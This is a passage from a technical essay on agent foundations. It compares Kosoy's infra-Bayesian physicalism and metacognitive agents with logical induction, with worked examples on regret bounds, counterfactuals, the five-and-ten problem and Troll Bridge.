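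Kosoy and Appel had already considered keeping only the maximal members in 2021. They called it an easy way to escape monotonicity but expected it to damage the agent's ability to learn, because it breaks the link between knowing more and having fewer possibilities. It is still unknown whether they were right, because the framework has no learning theory. Ogren names this lack as the biggest remaining gap. Such a theory will have to account for the fact that an agent can learn that a program runs but can't confidently learn that it doesn't.

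The revision doesn't make single distributions usable either. Its second condition involves the same changes of output as before, so an agent that gives each output a probability of 0.5 still gets 2U + R ≤ 1. If the agent believes that H is equally likely to print 0 or 1, then even with the conservative transform, H counts as running in every full distribution after the agent unplugs the computer. The expected loss stays at 10, so the agent again has no reason to unplug the computer.

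## Second disagreement: learning from a stream of proofs or choosing what to compute

A logical inductor learns about programs from theorems that arrive in an order it doesn't choose. In a 2019 online discussion with Abram Demski, Kosoy proposed instead giving the agent a computer and letting it decide what to run. She called this Turing reinforcement learning, because the agent learns from rewards and its computer is a universal Turing machine. She now calls such agents metacognitive. Infra-Bayesian physicalism builds on them, which is why a physicalist agent has a computer whose output it treats as correct.

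### An agent with two interfaces

A metacognitive agent has an external interface, through which it acts on the world and observes it, and an internal interface, through which it runs programs and sees their outputs. Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), an overview of her research program, explains that a learning algorithm can then form joint beliefs about computations and the world. For example, if the agent is sure that a lamp shows the output of Q, it can learn about Q by watching the lamp and about the lamp by running Q.

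In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer has to decide in advance which hypotheses require little enough computation to include in the agent's list. A metacognitive agent can consider a hypothesis that refers to a program requiring a lot of computation, and decide later whether to run it. Unlike a physicalist agent, it still describes the world in terms of its own actions and observations.

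The agent's prior about the world can also be a program. Kosoy calls this putting beliefs "inside quotation", because the agent has the text of its prior but must discover what it implies. For example, Solomonoff's prior is defined by picking a program at random, favoring short ones, and running it to generate a world. This definition is short, but nobody can tell which worlds it makes likely without knowing what a great many programs do.

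Each computational universe supplies the missing outputs, which turns the recipe into an ordinary probability distribution over worlds. For example, suppose the recipe picks program Q with probability 3/4 and program N with probability 1/4, and a lamp is green if the chosen program prints 1 and red if it prints 0.

| What the agent knows about the programs | Possible outputs of (Q, N) | Chance of green |
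|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0), (1, 1) | 0 to 1 |
| N = 1 − Q | (0, 1), (1, 0) | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| Q prints 1 and N prints 0 | (1, 0) | 0.75 |

The agent can get from the first row to the last without looking at the lamp. The remaining 25% chance of red comes from the recipe's random choice, and only an observation can remove it.

Quoted priors also change where nonrealizability appears. No program can give the correct output of every program, so the agent's hypotheses about computations are always incomplete. But if some program generates the world, the agent can describe the world exactly by naming that program. The agent is then uncertain only about what that program does.

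Choosing what to compute is most useful when the world contains traps, which are irreversible bad outcomes. If one of two unmarked switches destroys the agent, the agent can't safely learn which one by trying them. It can only make the best choice under its prior. Finding that choice is NP-hard even with a few simple hypotheses, so most computer scientists believe that no efficient method works in every case. But running a program is usually harmless, so the agent can still experiment on its computer. Kosoy expects that an agent that survives long enough can learn most facts about computations and use them to approximate the best choice.

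Running a program can cause harm. The code might exploit a flaw in the hardware, or simulate a hostile agent that escapes the simulation. An agent that is certain that computing has no side effects could run such code without hesitation. Kosoy suggests slightly randomizing the code that the agent runs each time, but no theorem yet shows that this works.

### What an agent can do with spare computing time

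Demski had argued that an agent should be able to learn a lot about a situation by reasoning before observing it. Kosoy answered with an example involving two hypotheses, H1 and H2, and a mathematical statement M. The example doesn't depend on particular numbers, but invented ones make it easier to follow.

Every morning, a machine displays a position from a small board game. A minute later, a lamp turns green if the first player can force a win and red otherwise. Before the lamp lights, the agent may bet on the color. It gains 1 if it is right, loses 1 if it is wrong, and gets 0 if it doesn't bet.

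- H1 says that the lamp shows the output of a search program, which contains only the rules of the game and tries every line of play. This program is 100 bits long and takes an hour to run.
- H2 says that the lamp shows the output of a catalog program, which contains a long list of patterns that together cover every position. It is 10,000 bits long and takes a second to run.
- M says that the two programs always give the same output.

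All three are true, but the agent can learn some faster than others. Suppose its prior halves the weight of a hypothesis for every additional bit, and the main rival is the hypothesis that the lamp's color is a fair coin toss. Every correct prediction doubles a hypothesis's weight relative to this rival. H1 therefore matches the rival's weight after about 100 days, while H2 would need about 10,000 days, or 27 years.

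After 100 days the agent can be fairly confident of H1, having spent an hour each day checking that morning's position. It still can't make money, because the search takes an hour and the lamp turns on after a minute. But its computer is idle for the other 23 hours, so the agent can run the search program on positions it makes up and look for a faster program that gives the same results. If each run provides one bit of evidence toward the catalog program's 10,000 bits, the agent needs about 435 days to learn M. H1 and M together imply that the lamp shows the catalog program's output, so from then on the agent can gain 1 every morning without having had to learn H2 from the lamp.

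With a computer ten times as fast, learning M would take about 43 days. Learning H2 directly would still take 27 years, because the machine shows only one position a day.

This calculation counts examples but leaves out the work of finding the catalog program among the roughly 2^10,000 programs of that length. The agent needs an efficient way to find patterns, which exists only for restricted classes of programs, such as certain automata. The positions the agent makes up also have to resemble those on the machine.

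Kosoy aims for a general guarantee that an agent can make full use of a mathematical hypothesis combined with a physical one after enough program runs for the complexity of the first and enough observations for the complexity of the second. Even the part about observations can't hold in its simplest form. If an agent gets no reward until it enters a random 20-bit password, it needs about 524,000 attempts on average, although the password adds only 20 bits to the description of the world. More computation wouldn't reduce that number, because the password is random.

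A logical inductor could learn M too. If "the two programs agree on position x" has a proof for each x, the prices of these statements approach 1. But the agent would have to wait for the search program's results, which would arrive mixed in with every other theorem whose proof is short enough. Most of these theorems would be irrelevant, and their number grows exponentially with the length of the proofs.

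### Kosoy's four criticisms of logical induction

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* lists four shortcomings of logical induction, but says it might turn out to be useful in the theory of metacognitive agents.

The first is that logical induction evaluates an agent's beliefs, but we want to know how well the agent achieves its goals. Kosoy asked Demski why an agent should care whether traders could exploit its prices if nobody in its environment can make those trades. Demski granted that this was a weakness and that a formal connection to more practical criteria would be welcome, but replied that the trading criterion implies many properties that are appealing for other reasons.

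*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, which Demski co-wrote, answers part of this criticism by evaluating the agent's choices. If an efficient method can identify an option with a guaranteed payoff in every round, the agent is guaranteed a long-run average reward at least as high as the average of those payoffs. However, the guarantee has no bound on how long this takes, and it covers only rewards in the current round.

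It is also a separate theory, so it doesn't show that a logical inductor's prices are good enough to act on. Oesterheld and colleagues conjecture that one could build their kind of agent from a logical inductor that sometimes chooses its actions at random. Proving this would largely answer Kosoy's first criticism, at least in the long run, while finding a decision problem in which every agent built this way keeps earning too little would confirm the criticism.

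Kosoy's second criticism is that logical induction has no useful rates of convergence and learns from a fixed sequence of theorems, which she expects to be astronomically inefficient. Garrabrant and colleagues concede most of this in their introduction, where they write that their algorithm uses resources inefficiently, has poor convergence bounds, and does not "think about what to think about".

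The fixed sequence may be the easier part to repair. The algorithm sets each day's prices using only the theorems that have appeared so far, so a designer could let earlier prices influence which program the deductive process runs next, as long as every theorem still appears eventually. But running programs in a terrible order would satisfy the criterion equally well. To answer the criticism, someone would have to prove a limit on how many programs the agent must run before its prices are accurate enough for a given decision.

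### A market with rates

Market-based methods can have good rates. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) construct a prediction market, inspired in part by logical induction, with explicit bounds on its errors. In each round, an agent takes an action and observes an outcome. Each hypothesis gives a set of possible distributions over outcomes for every action and has its own bettor. The market offers a single set of odds, chosen so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever the outcome.

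For example, suppose a lamp turns green with a probability of at least 0.7 under some hypothesis, and the market quotes 0.5. The bettor compares the quote with the nearest distribution in the hypothesis's set, which gives green a probability of 0.7. By Appel and Kosoy's formula, the bettor's wealth is multiplied by about 1.20 if the lamp turns green and about 0.80 if it turns red. This is a fair bet at the market's odds, but if the true probability is 0.7, the bettor gains about 8% per round on average. The odds eventually have to move, because otherwise the bettor would end up with more than all the wealth in the market. The bettor stops betting once the market quotes 0.7 or higher.

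A market can be consistent with the hypothesis but too optimistic, for example if it always quotes 0.9 when green gives a reward and its true probability is 0.8. Appel and Kosoy therefore add a pessimistic bettor that profits whenever the market overestimates the reward.

The bounds are quite strong. With 1,000 hypotheses, one of which is true, the market's total error is at most ln(2 × 1,000/0.01), or about 12.2, with probability at least 99%. The error in a round is the squared Hellinger distance between the market's odds and the nearest distribution that the true hypothesis allows. It ranges from 0 to 1 and is about 0.021 when the market quotes 0.5 and the hypothesis requires at least 0.7. The market can therefore be this far off in at most about 580 rounds, however long it runs. With the same confidence, it overestimates rewards between 0 and 1 by at most 470 in total over 10,000 rounds,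 or 0.047 per round. Over a million rounds, the limit falls to 0.0047 per round.

Appel and Kosoy then combine the market with a rule for choosing actions and prove regret bounds, which limit how far the agent's reward falls below the best that the true hypothesis guarantees. For environments with few states, their bound grows with the square root of the number of episodes, T, while the best earlier bound grew with T^(2/3). After a million episodes, these terms are 1,000 and 10,000, ignoring the other factors in the bounds.

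This guarantee is about what the agent achieves, and it includes rates. In a later comment on her own overview, Kosoy describes Appel's work as finally sketching a unified picture of logical induction and infra-Bayesianism. It is still a sketch because the hypotheses cover what the agent observes but not the outputs of programs it hasn't run, and the agent has no internal computer. A full answer to the second criticism would need the same kind of bound for a market in which some of the agent's actions run programs and the hypotheses link the programs' outputs to the world.

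### Computing costs and self-improvement

The third criticism, that logical induction neglects how much computation is required, applies to both sides. Logical induction accounts for the traders' running time, but the market itself takes far longer to run. The agents in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* need only slightly more time than the hypotheses they test, so the problem isn't inherent to this line of research. Appel and Kosoy say their own algorithm is not computationally efficient.

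Kosoy told Demski that, even for ordinary Bayesian agents, efficient algorithms with regret bounds were known only for poor classes of hypotheses, such as environments with few states. For some rich classes, such as all short programs with a fixed polynomial time limit, no such algorithm can exist. She hopes that a useful class lies in between, and suspects that the success of deep learning is a sign that one does. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, an outside review that predates Appel and Kosoy's bounds, calls the general guarantees then available for infra-Bayesian agents "pretty weak", but says it is plausible that the theory brings us closer to good ones. The criticism would favor metacognitive agents if somebody found an efficient algorithm for them that works with a rich class of hypotheses, but so far it mostly describes a problem that all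 the approaches share.

Kosoy's last criticism is that a logical inductor doesn't use what it has learned to improve its own learning. It learns which traders to rely on, because successful ones gain influence over the prices. But the procedure that sets the prices never changes, even if one of the traders contains a method that would find those prices much faster.

A metacognitive agent might do better because its prior is a program that it can study. It can have hypotheses in which facts about other programs follow a quoted prior, so what it learns about that prior could guide how it learns about those programs. Kosoy says only that the agent can "arguably" improve its learning algorithm this way. To turn this into a real advantage, she would need an algorithm that provably learns later facts with less computing because of the earlier ones. The comparison should include the computing used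 to study the prior, since an agent could easily spend more time improving its methods than it saves.

### Whether logic helps an agent act

The discussion that led to Turing reinforcement learning was about whether logic is useful to an agent with goals. Demski argues that it is, by comparing it with prediction. An agent needs high rewards, but it gets much more feedback from predicting what it will see, and hypotheses that predict well tend to be useful for choosing actions. An agent could also practice by reasoning about hypothetical cases. Once it understands the rules of chess, for example, its progress should depend on how long it thinks, and it shouldn't need thousands of real games.

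Kosoy wanted to judge both prediction and logic by regret bounds. These bounds refer only to rewards, but the algorithms she uses to prove them choose a model of the environment according to the agent's current beliefs and act on that model, so prediction has a demonstrated use. She wasn't convinced that logic has one, though she said she would be very interested in being proved wrong. An agent can run each program only for a limited time, and she suspected that any practical method that came from proving theorems about longer runs could be replaced by a simpler one without logic.

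They disagreed less than this suggests. Demski's main point was that an agent can test ways of reasoning on programs it can run, then apply the successful ones to programs it can't. Kosoy thought this had merit, and her example with H1, H2 and M shows how it could work without formal logic. A theorem prover is also a program, so a metacognitive agent could run one, notice that its results keep agreeing with the outputs of other programs, and begin to rely on it. The agent would then be using logic because it works, which is also why it uses the catalog program.

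Kosoy later asked for a specific scenario in which an infra-Bayesian agent would fail because it doesn't respect logic. Demski didn't think he could produce one, and didn't want to argue that such an agent is defective. He claimed that logical reasoning is an important part of rationality, so a theory that leaves it out explains less. Logical induction had helped him understand how a mathematician can reasonably find a conjecture probable, whether or not this improves regret bounds.

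Goals about an unlimited future may be the best place to look for a practical difference. Suppose an agent wants only that somebody presses a button at some time. It could put this off forever, always expecting to press the button later. No finite run of a program can confirm that the button is never pressed, but a logical inductor can assign a probability to this statement. Demski sketched an argument that an agent using these probabilities would eventually press the button. If it never did, the statement would be true and could not be refuted, so its probability would stay above some positive number. Waiting would then look worse than pressing the button, because pressing makes success practically certain.

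Kosoy is skeptical of goals that refer to an unlimited future, but said she would like to see a rigorous theorem. Such a theorem would show only that logic helps with those goals. To show that logic helps more generally, Demski would need to find a class of ordinary tasks in which agents that use formal logic provably get more reward with the same amount of computing. Kosoy would be right if somebody proved that an agent that learns from running programs always does nearly as well as agents that use formal logic.

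### Secret evidence

Demski also considers infra-Bayesian updating too rigid. An infra-Bayesian agent changes its beliefs by applying a fixed rule to what it observes, but people often change theirs in other ways. For example, someone can go to bed undecided about a question and wake up with a firm opinion, without being able to name anything they learned overnight.

Radical probabilism, a view associated with the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, holds that such changes are rational if the beliefs at different times are consistent with each other. One requirement is that today's probability should equal the expected value of tomorrow's probability. Logical inductors satisfy a version of this in the limit. No update rule determines how their prices change from day to day, and many different price histories meet the logical induction criterion.

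Kosoy replied that changing one's mind in this way is equivalent to updating on "secret evidence", and that a metacognitive agent has such evidence. In the earlier quoted-prior example, suppose the agent has proved that N = 1 − Q, so at midnight its probability of a green lamp is anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75. By morning it is exactly 0.75, though the agent hasn't looked at the lamp. The change would have no apparent cause if we could see only the agent's beliefs about the lamp, but if we could also see the internal interface, we would know that it ran Q during the night and got a 1. The rule was fixed throughout, and this mathematical result was part of the evidence.

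Demski agreed that one can describe such changes as updates on a hidden channel, but wanted a theory that doesn't have to say what the channel contains. The trading criterion meets this need because it specifies which changes are acceptable whatever goes on inside the agent. For example, people revise what they want after reflection and often can't list their reasons, so Demski thinks a model of an AI learning a person's values should allow for such revisions. Kosoy finds it easy to imagine that she has a fixed utility function, apart from some inconsistency in how she discounts the future. She also gives arguments about human nature less weight than arguments about rational agents in general.

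Demski then asked whether a metacognitive agent could imitate any reasoner of this more flexible kind by simulating it and trusting the results. Kosoy was fairly sure it could. A logical inductor, for instance, is a program, so the agent could in principle run one and consult its prices. Both recognized that this could take a great deal of computation. As a compromise, Kosoy suggested using opaque programs as components of hypotheses that also have some explicit structure.

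The open question is how much more computing a metacognitive agent needs to reproduce an unexploitable sequence of beliefs. If a theorem showed that it can reproduce any such sequence with only a little more, the rigidity of its update rule would be harmless. An example in which the simulation always takes vastly longer would give Demski a good reason to want a more flexible rule.

### Markets with two prices

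Demski suspects that a single theory could contain both radical probabilism and infra-Bayesianism, and that it might involve a market with a spread, a gap between its buying and selling prices. An agent that believes the chance of P printing a 7 is between 0.08 and 0.12 would pay up to 8 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if P prints 7, and sell one for 12 cents or more. At 10 cents it would do neither, whereas a logical inductor has to buy and sell at the same price.

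Separate spreads for individual statements don't capture everything in an infra-Bayesian belief. If the agent knows only that Q and N print opposite digits, it would pay nothing for a ticket on "Q prints 1" or a ticket on "N prints 1" alone, but it would pay a full dollar for the pair, since exactly one of them wins. The market would therefore have to quote prices for combinations of tickets too. If it quoted a buying price for every bet, these prices would determine a convex set of distributions, because such a set and its worst-case expectations determine each other.

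For a market with separate buying and selling prices, the trading criterion would also need a rule that makes the gap between them shrink when evidence or computation justifies it, preferably at a known rate. Otherwise, the market could buy everything at $0 and sell everything at $1. It could then never lose money to anyone, so it would satisfy the criterion without learning anything. A market with a single price can't do this, so traders force it to learn.

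Appel and Kosoy avoid this problem by quoting single odds and leaving the sets of distributions to the bettors. Their regret bounds show that this is enough for an agent whose hypotheses are about its own observations. It wouldn't be enough for a physicalist agent, because exact probabilities for the outputs of programs would commit it to believing that the world runs all of them. A market for that agent would have to keep a spread on every program that the world might not run, and still narrow the spread when the agent runs it.

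## Third disagreement: how an agent reasons about its own unknown decision

An agent's own program is one of those whose output it doesn't know. If it simulated itself to find out what it will do, the simulation would have to simulate itself too, and so on forever. A forecast from somebody else wouldn't help, because the agent might listen to it and do the opposite, as Kosoy told AXRP.

To decide, the agent has to ask what would happen if it took each possible action. It will take only one of them, so most of these questions are about counterpossibles. Infra-Bayesian physicalism answers them by narrowing a set of possibilities, while decision theories built on logical inductors use conditional probabilities.

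### The agent's program on its own list

Let G be the agent's program, which takes the history so far and outputs the next action. Since the list of programs includes G applied to every possible history, each computational universe specifies a complete policy. Suppose the agent acts three times, always has two options, and makes one of two observations after each of its first two actions. Then there are 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 histories and 2^21 policies, or about two million.

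The theory evaluates a policy in three steps:

1. Apply the bridge transform to every hypothesis, and mix the results using the prior's weights.
2. Keep only the contributions that put all their mass on possibilities consistent with the policy.
3. Take the largest expected loss among them.

The agent then follows the policy with the smallest result. The second step is the same conjunction that lets an agent suppose that Q prints 0, except that here the supposition is about the agent itself.

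This works only if the agent is ignorant enough about what it will do. Suppose action a has a loss of 0.1 and action b has a loss of 1, so a is better. The conjunction removes mass without rescaling the rest, so an action's score depends on how likely the agent thought the action was.

| Belief about its own action | Score of a | Score of b | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| a with 0.99, b with 0.01 | 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.099 | 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 | b |
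| Certainly a | 0.1 | 0 | b |
| Certainly b | 0 | 1 | a |
| 0.5 each | 0.05 | 0.5 | a |
| Total ignorance | 0.1 | 1 | a |

In the first row, b wins because the agent has discarded 99% of the mass. In the second and third rows, the agent does the opposite of what it was certain it would do. Under total ignorance, the set contains one distribution with all its mass on a and another with all its mass on b, so neither action loses any mass and both scores are correct.

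Equal probabilities also rank the actions correctly. But, as with Q, every full distribution would then count G as running on every input, so the agent would expect to make every possible observation. The ranking would also become unreliable once the agent learned something that made one action more likely.

### Real memories and made-up ones

Kosoy and Appel define "consistent with the policy" in two ways. The naive rule, their Definition 1.4, requires G to follow the policy after every history, including histories that never happen. The fair rule, Definition 1.5, requires this only after histories that meet two conditions:

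- At every earlier point in the history, the world settles that G outputs the action that the history records.
- Everything the agent's computer reports in the history is true in the computational universe being considered.

The first condition excludes false memories. Suppose the agent loses 10 unless the world runs a program W, and one of two switches starts W. The agent can find out which one with a harmless test. It has two hypotheses:

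- With weight 0.4, the left switch works. The agent does the test, sees the result "left", and chooses a switch.
- With weight 0.6, the right switch works, and nobody ever runs the agent from the beginning. A prankster runs G once, with a made-up memory of doing the test and seeing "left", and flips whichever switch G chooses.

Under the naive rule, choosing left after seeing "left" has an expected loss of 0.6 × 10 = 6, compared with 0.4 × 10 = 4 for choosing right, so the agent goes against the test and chooses right. Under the fair rule, the policy does not affect what G does for the prankster. Murphy picks the wrong switch there, so the loss in that case is 10 whatever the policy is. Choosing left still has an expected loss of 6, but the expected loss of choosing right rises to 10, so the agent trusts its memory and chooses left.

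Kosoy told Filan that an agent using the naive rule could never learn anything with certainty, because it couldn't rely on its memories. The drawback of the fair rule is that, if the prankster exists, the agent gives up control it really has over the switch.

The rule requires logical continuity, not physical continuity. An agent that goes under anesthesia and wakes up with the same history has a continuous memory. So does a simulation that starts at the beginning and runs G at every step. A simulation does not meet this requirement if it starts with a memory of the agent doing something the agent wouldn't do.

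Kosoy and Appel call the fair rule tentative. In its favor, they prove that it depends only on what a policy does after histories the policy could lead to. They also translate ordinary hypotheses, in which an environment responds to the agent's actions, into physicalist ones by adding total ignorance about the policy. For a selfish agent, each policy then keeps the expected loss it had in the ordinary theory, as long as the environment doesn't react to what the agent would have done in other circumstances.

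They haven't proved that agents using the rule learn well. Kosoy expects at least a simple guarantee: if an experiment reveals which universe the agent is in without adding to the agent's loss, that loss should be what it would have been if the agent had known from the start. She expects the same for programs that the agent can run without adding to its loss.

### How a program can contain its own text

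To look for itself in the world, the agent needs the text of G. A program can't include a full copy of itself, since the copy would need to include another copy. The standard solution is quining, where the program has a working part and a quotation of that part. It reconstructs its text by writing out the quotation twice, once with quotation marks and once without.

The agent's instructions are then roughly "find the best policy for a program with my text, and follow it". Many different texts are fixed points of these instructions, and they don't always do equally well. Suppose a predictor runs one such program, G1, and puts $1,000,000 in a closed box only if G1 leaves an open box with $1,000 untouched. When G1 itself faces this choice, it leaves the $1,000 because its own output determines whether the closed box is full, and it gets $1,000,000. A second program, G2, follows the same instructions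 but has a different text. If G2 treats G1's output as independent of its own, it takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000.

The theory can therefore give more than one recommendation for the same problem. Kosoy suggests this may be useful in some puzzles where one fixed point does worse than an agent that considers only the causal effects of its actions, because another fixed point might do as well as that agent.

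People don't know their own source code, if they have any. Kosoy replies that someone who wants advice from the theory can follow a procedure that quines its own text. If an outside observer wants to measure how well an agent satisfies the theory, only the observer needs to know the agent's code.

### Conditioning on an action the agent never takes

Dividing each score in the first row of the table by the action's probability fixes the row while keeping ordinary probabilities. The results are 0.099/0.99 = 0.1 for a and 0.01/0.01 = 1 for b. This is conditioning, and an agent built on a logical inductor can do the same with prices. It calculates its expected reward conditional on each action and takes the action with the highest expected reward. This method has difficulty with actions that the agent almost never takes.

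The usual example is the five-and-ten problem, which *Embedded Agency* uses to introduce counterfactuals about one's own actions. An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and cares only about money. In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Garrabrant describes how such an agent might always take the $5. Suppose one trader starts with most of the market's wealth and bets that taking the $5 bill would bring $5 and that taking the $10 bill would bring nothing. Each bet is refunded if the agent doesn't take that bill. The agent takes the $5, so the trader loses nothing on the accurate bet, gets its money back on the false one, and can make the same bets the next day.

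*passing troll bridge* finds a gap in this argument. Once a proof appears that taking the $10 brings $10, a trader that bets on it can't lose in any plausible world, so the algorithm's budget step doesn't shrink its orders. Even a poor trader can then bet enough to overwhelm the rich one. But according to the same post, a suitable order of proofs could probably still lead any logical inductor to take either bill. Garrabrant's example is also deliberately simple, because he is interested in problems where the agent can't prove what each action would bring and has to generalize from experience.

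One remedy is to make the agent explore by taking each action with some small probability ε. The agent then gets evidence about both bills, and takes the $10 in nearly all the rounds where it isn't exploring. But an agent that makes many decisions will sometimes take a disastrous action while exploring. With 10,000 decisions and an ε of 0.001, it would explore a given bad option about ten times.

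Taking an action as exploration can also have different consequences from choosing it reliably. Suppose the agent gets whichever bill it takes, plus $100 times the probability that a predictor gives to its taking the $5. The predictor has the same information as the agent, so it can't foresee when the agent will explore. When the agent does explore, the prediction is already fixed, so taking the $10 always brings $5 more. The agent therefore learns to take the $10 and ends up with about $10 a round, whereas it would get about $105 if it reliably took the $5. Garrabrant argues that, for the same reason, such an agent would defect in a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent that tries to imitate it.

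A physicalist agent can do better here if it has a hypothesis in which the prediction depends on G's output. When the agent supposes that G takes the $5, it keeps only possibilities in which the predictor predicts this, so it compares $105 with $10. Kosoy told Filan that infra-Bayesian agents roughly follow functional decision theory in such problems. Under that theory, an agent chooses as if it were setting its algorithm's output everywhere the algorithm runs.

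The physicalist agent isn't immune to the five-and-ten problem, however. It can have a hypothesis under which taking the $10 bill yields nothing, and it will never refute this hypothesis if it never takes the bill. To avoid this, it would need a prior that gives such hypotheses little weight, as well as regret bounds, which physicalist agents don't yet have.

Garrabrant's other obstacle concerns information that an agent would be better off ignoring. Before choosing between a $5 bill and a $10 bill, the agent sees a random bit that a very powerful predictor can't see. When the bit is 1, the agent gets an extra $100 if the predictor expects that it would have taken the $5 after a 0. The best policy is to take the $5 after a 0 and the $10 after a 1, which earns an average of (5 + 110)/2 = $57.50. But after seeing a 0, the agent gains nothing by taking the $5, and after seeing a 1, it can no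 longer affect what it would have done after a 0. A logical inductor agent therefore ends up taking the $10 every time, for an average of $10.

This kind of problem comes up in poker, where players sometimes play a weak hand like a strong one, at some cost, so that their play reveals less when the hand really is strong. An ordinary Bayesian can solve the problem by going back to its prior and choosing a whole policy. A logical inductor's prices don't come from updating a prior, so it has no prior to go back to. A physicalist agent always chooses a whole policy, and if it gives the bit a probability of one half, it finds the better policy. If the bit is the output of a program, as in logical counterfactual mugging, the choice also depends on how much the agent's hypotheses leave open about that output.

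### Troll Bridge

Demski's *Troll Bridge* describes a harder test, devised by Sam Eisenstat, for agents that reason about themselves. An agent wants to cross a bridge, and a troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses for a bad reason. Crossing safely is worth 10, an explosion is worth −10, and wading through the stream instead is worth 0.

In the purely logical version, the agent looks for proofs about what each action brings, and takes the action with the best result. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and the axioms of arithmetic are inconsistent. Let X be the statement "if the agent crosses, the bridge explodes". The argument goes as follows:

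1. Suppose the axioms prove X, and the agent crosses anyway.
2. The agent crosses only if it has also proved that crossing brings a better result than −10. The two results contradict each other, so the axioms are inconsistent.
3. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, which makes X true.

This argument can be carried out within the axioms, so they prove "if X is provable, then X". By Löb's theorem, axioms that prove this also prove X. The agent finds the proof and does not cross the bridge.

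An agent that acts only on proofs has good reason to stay off the bridge, since it can't prove that its own axioms are consistent. Demski objects to its reasoning, because the agent is certain that the bridge will explode if it crosses and treats its decision as if it determined whether arithmetic is consistent. The mistake is clearer in the probabilistic version, where the agent weighs risks. This agent has a "chicken rule" that makes it cross whenever it gives crossing a probability of 0, because otherwise it couldn't calculate an expected reward conditional on crossing. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because of this rule. A similar proof then makes the agent certain that crossing leads to an explosion, so it refuses to cross even if the penalty for an explosion is only 0.000001.

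Demski writes that a logical inductor with exploration also fails, though he omits the proof. The inductor might cross safely for a long time, gaining 10 each time, until it finds the argument and stops crossing.

*passing troll bridge* describes a modified algorithm that seems to avoid this, though it calls the solution "horribly hacky". The algorithm limits how many shares a trader can trade at once, even on proved statements, so a proof of X would not immediately change the agent's mind. Step 2 then fails, and there is no proof of X to find. A rich trader that bets on a safe crossing keeps the agent crossing the bridge. The result depends on an unproved claim about gamblers with unequal wealth, and on proofs arriving in an unbiased order. The modified market doesn't quite satisfy the logical induction criterion, although it keeps the good properties that Garrabrant and colleagues proved.

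A more general remedy is to change what the agent means by "if I crossed". *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes a "subjective" theory of counterfactuals, in which an agent doesn't have to use what it can infer from assuming that it crosses to decide what would happen if it crossed. This blocks the argument, but the agent still needs another way to work out what would happen.

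Infra-Bayesian agents have no built-in rule that makes them respect logic, so it isn't obvious how to pose the problem for them. One rough attempt uses a program K that searches for a contradiction in the axioms for a huge but fixed number of steps and prints 1 if it finds one. The troll blows up the bridge if K prints 1. Let the loss be 10 minus the reward, so it is 0 for crossing safely, 10 for wading and 20 for an explosion. If the agent knows nothing about K, crossing has a worst-case expected loss of 20, so the agent wades. If the agent believes the chance of a 1 is at most 0.01, crossing has a worst-case expected loss of 0.2, so the agent crosses.

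Suppose the second agent accepts X as a theorem. It removes every universe in which it crosses and K prints 0. When it then supposes that it crosses, it can keep a mass of at most 0.01, all on explosions, so the expected loss is still 0.01 × 20 = 0.2. The agent crosses, whereas a proof of X stops Demski's agents from crossing. But its reason for crossing is now bad, because 99% of the mass has disappeared, as it did for action b. A troll designed for this agent could punish this reasoning.

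Kosoy suggested studying Troll Bridge with an infra-Bayesian version of modal logic, a logic of statements about provability, but said she didn't know what would result. The question still seems to be open. Demski finds it plausible that infra-Bayesian agents would cross without trouble, because they would eventually discard any hypothesis that did badly on the bridge. He doubts this would show what the correct reasoning is.

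He has a similar view of reinforcement learners that don't use logic. If the troll punishes exploration, a learner that starts out pessimistic about the bridge may never learn to cross, while an optimistic one keeps crossing. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* treats this problem as less severe than Troll Bridge, since only some learners fail.

There has been more progress on the related problem of whether an agent can trust its future self. Löb's theorem also made this hard to show for agents that act on proofs. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) notes that this obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, and sketches conditions under which such agents keep their properties over time.

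### A Bayesian agent that predicts itself

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) presents the clearest probabilistic rival to the physicalist treatment of decisions. Its embedded Bayesian agents have a single probability distribution over universes, each of which includes both the agent and its environment. The agent predicts its own actions along with its observations, and chooses the action that would be the best news about the universe it lives in.

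Suppose the agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against a program much like itself. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If the agent thinks the other program will make the same choice with probability 0.9, its expected reward is 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 for cooperating and 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4 for defecting, so it cooperates. It doesn't need to see the other program's code, because a prior that favors simple universes favors those with similar players, which take less text to describe than unrelated ones.

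These agents show that an agent that conditions on its own action doesn't need Knightian uncertainty about it. Unlike a physicalist agent, they don't also have to work out which programs the world runs.

These agents still face Garrabrant's first obstacle. Meulemans and colleagues prove that the agents come close to an equilibrium in which each responds optimally to its own beliefs. Those beliefs can be wrong about actions that nobody takes, so an agent convinced that taking the $10 bill would bring nothing could go on taking the $5. The stronger equilibrium they define, which reflects how similar the agents really are, isn't guaranteed.

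Their convergence results also require a "grain of truth", meaning that the true universe, including the agent, is among the agent's hypotheses. Kosoy and Appel set out to avoid this assumption. Meulemans and colleagues satisfy it with a reflective oracle, an idealized device that answers questions about programs that can consult the device. When a definite answer would lead to a contradiction, the oracle gives a random one. No ordinary computer can fully replace such an oracle.

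## A proposed learning standard for agents that must run programs to know their outputs

Physicalist agents have an ordinary computer instead of a reflective oracle. Running programs takes time, so what an agent knows about computations depends on how long it has used the computer. Kosoy has proposed a definition of learning for these agents, based on how well they do as this time grows. She hasn't yet proved that any agent satisfies it.

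The definition is about learning mathematics, because traps rule out a general guarantee about the physical world. Suppose a robot has to cross a canyon by either an old bridge, which may collapse and destroy it, or a safe but slow road. It can't safely test the bridge, but with enough simulations it can find the best route according to its prior about the physical world, even though that prior may be wrong about bridges.

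### A Simulator, a Learner and a Controller

Kosoy divides the agent into three parts:

- The Simulator is a universal computer. It receives commands to start or stop programs, and it reports their outputs.
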